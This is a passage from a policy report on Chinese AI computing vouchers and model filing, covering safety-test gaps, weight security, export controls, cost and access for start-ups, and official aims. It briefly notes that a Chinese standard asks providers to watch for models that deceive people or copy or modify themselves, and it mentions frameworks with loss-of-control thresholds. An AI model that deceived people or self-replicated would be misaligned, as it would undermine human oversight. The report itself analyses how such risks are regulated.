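In places with no such clause, the link between vouchers and filing is only practical. A start-up can use a Shanghai voucher to train its model, but it has to file before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

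### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

TC260-003 told providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no question bank or pass mark for these dangers. Its content section might catch a plain request for help with terrorism. That section would not show whether an AI agent could break into a company's network, or whether a model could solve difficult laboratory problems. A model can therefore pass these tests and still write exploits as readily as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's evaluation.

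Newer Chinese frameworks cover these risks more fully. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee helped produce in September 2025, includes loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Both frameworks are voluntary, and Beijing's voucher guide does not require either.

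Filing does even less to protect model weights. The first version of the governance framework, from 2024, listed theft and alteration of a model's parameters as risks, but a recipient can get a filing number without security comparable to RAND's SL2. The standard's rules on training data and answers would not stop an employee from taking the weights.

China is also developing a control that does affect model weights. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered with the authorities to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper. This procedure lets the state review what a company deliberately sends abroad, but it doesn't prevent theft.

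### Time, cost and access for small developers

Model filing in Beijing took an average of two months by February 2026, after officials introduced individual guidance for applicants, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The average may leave out companies that gave up, if officials counted only completed filings.

None of the official documents gives a typical cost, but we can estimate it roughly from the size of the tests. If staff spend two minutes on each of 4,000 training items and 1,600 answers, and five minutes writing each of 3,000 questions, the work takes about 437 hours, or 0.7 percent of a year's work at a company with thirty employees. At 200 yuan an hour, that costs about 87,000 yuan, much less than Chongqing's award. The estimate leaves out the engineering needed to clean the data or retrain a model that fails, which could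 cost far more.

The CAC's totals don't show how many small companies have filed. China had 10,740 companies working on models, agents, robots and related products in June 2026, according to figures from the country's internet information centre reported by El Balad. Even if every filing came from a different company in this group, only about 12 percent would have filed. Many of the others may not need to file, because they make robots or build on another company's model.

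Filing has spread geographically. Beijing had about 30 percent of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The Beijing news site Jingbao (2026) reported 325 filings in the city by late October, which was about 26 percent of the national total. This does not prove that small developers' share grew, since a large company can file several services in any province.

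The programme rules set limits but don't name recipients, so it is also unclear who gets most of the voucher money. Five companies claiming the maximum could use up E-Town's annual budget of 100 million yuan. Langfang's draft would spread 10 million yuan across at least ten recipients. Shanghai promises to "subsidise early and small" by covering up to 100% of a young company's chip rent for a year, whereas Beijing's 2025 threshold of 80 million yuan excluded almost all start-ups.

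A refund also does little for a company that can't find chips to rent. When cities announced some of the first vouchers, worth $140,000 to $280,000, Charlie Chai of 86Research said the vouchers would help with cost but not with the scarcity of chips (OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*). Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their advanced chips for themselves and important clients, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*.

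In July 2026, however, AFPBB News reported that some public computing centres used less than 30 percent of their capacity. CAICT's report on AI computing infrastructure (2025) says centres led by local governments have yet to deliver their full value. It also says smaller centres can train models with up to tens of billions of parameters, while training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of around 10,000 chips. A voucher for an underused local centre may therefore help a start-up adapt a model without bringing the company near the frontier.

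### What officials and outside analysts say about the aims

Officials describe the vouchers as economic policy. Shanghai's 2025 measures aim to lower the cost of innovation and spread the use of AI, and Yicai (2026) reports that the city's planners also want to help private companies rent computing power for training. Jiangxi province's voucher rules also aim to make companies more willing to use computing power and data. None of these aims concerns theft or dangerous capabilities.

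The CAC says filing promotes both innovation and the regulated use of generative AI. According to El Balad, the internet information centre describes China's approach as inclusive and cautious, and says practical uses and governance now get more attention than technical problems alone.

Outside analysts broadly agree about the economic aims. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, emphasises China's effort to spread AI through the wider economy as well as develop it. Shanghai Metals Market sees vouchers as a way for regions to compete for investment and fill their data centres.

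The sharper disagreement is over what "safety" means. In its translation of *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data, CSET notes that the term includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. A ministry in another country that copied the filing condition would therefore have to replace most of the test questions.

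CSET also doubts whether the authorities can enforce the national standard's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The CAC did deal with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). Companies can therefore face consequences, but the figure does not indicate how many of them had failed the standard's tests.

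China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on an AI law, which could require tests for hacking and biological weapons risks. Beijing could add these tests to its voucher guide sooner, since it has already rewritten the guide once.
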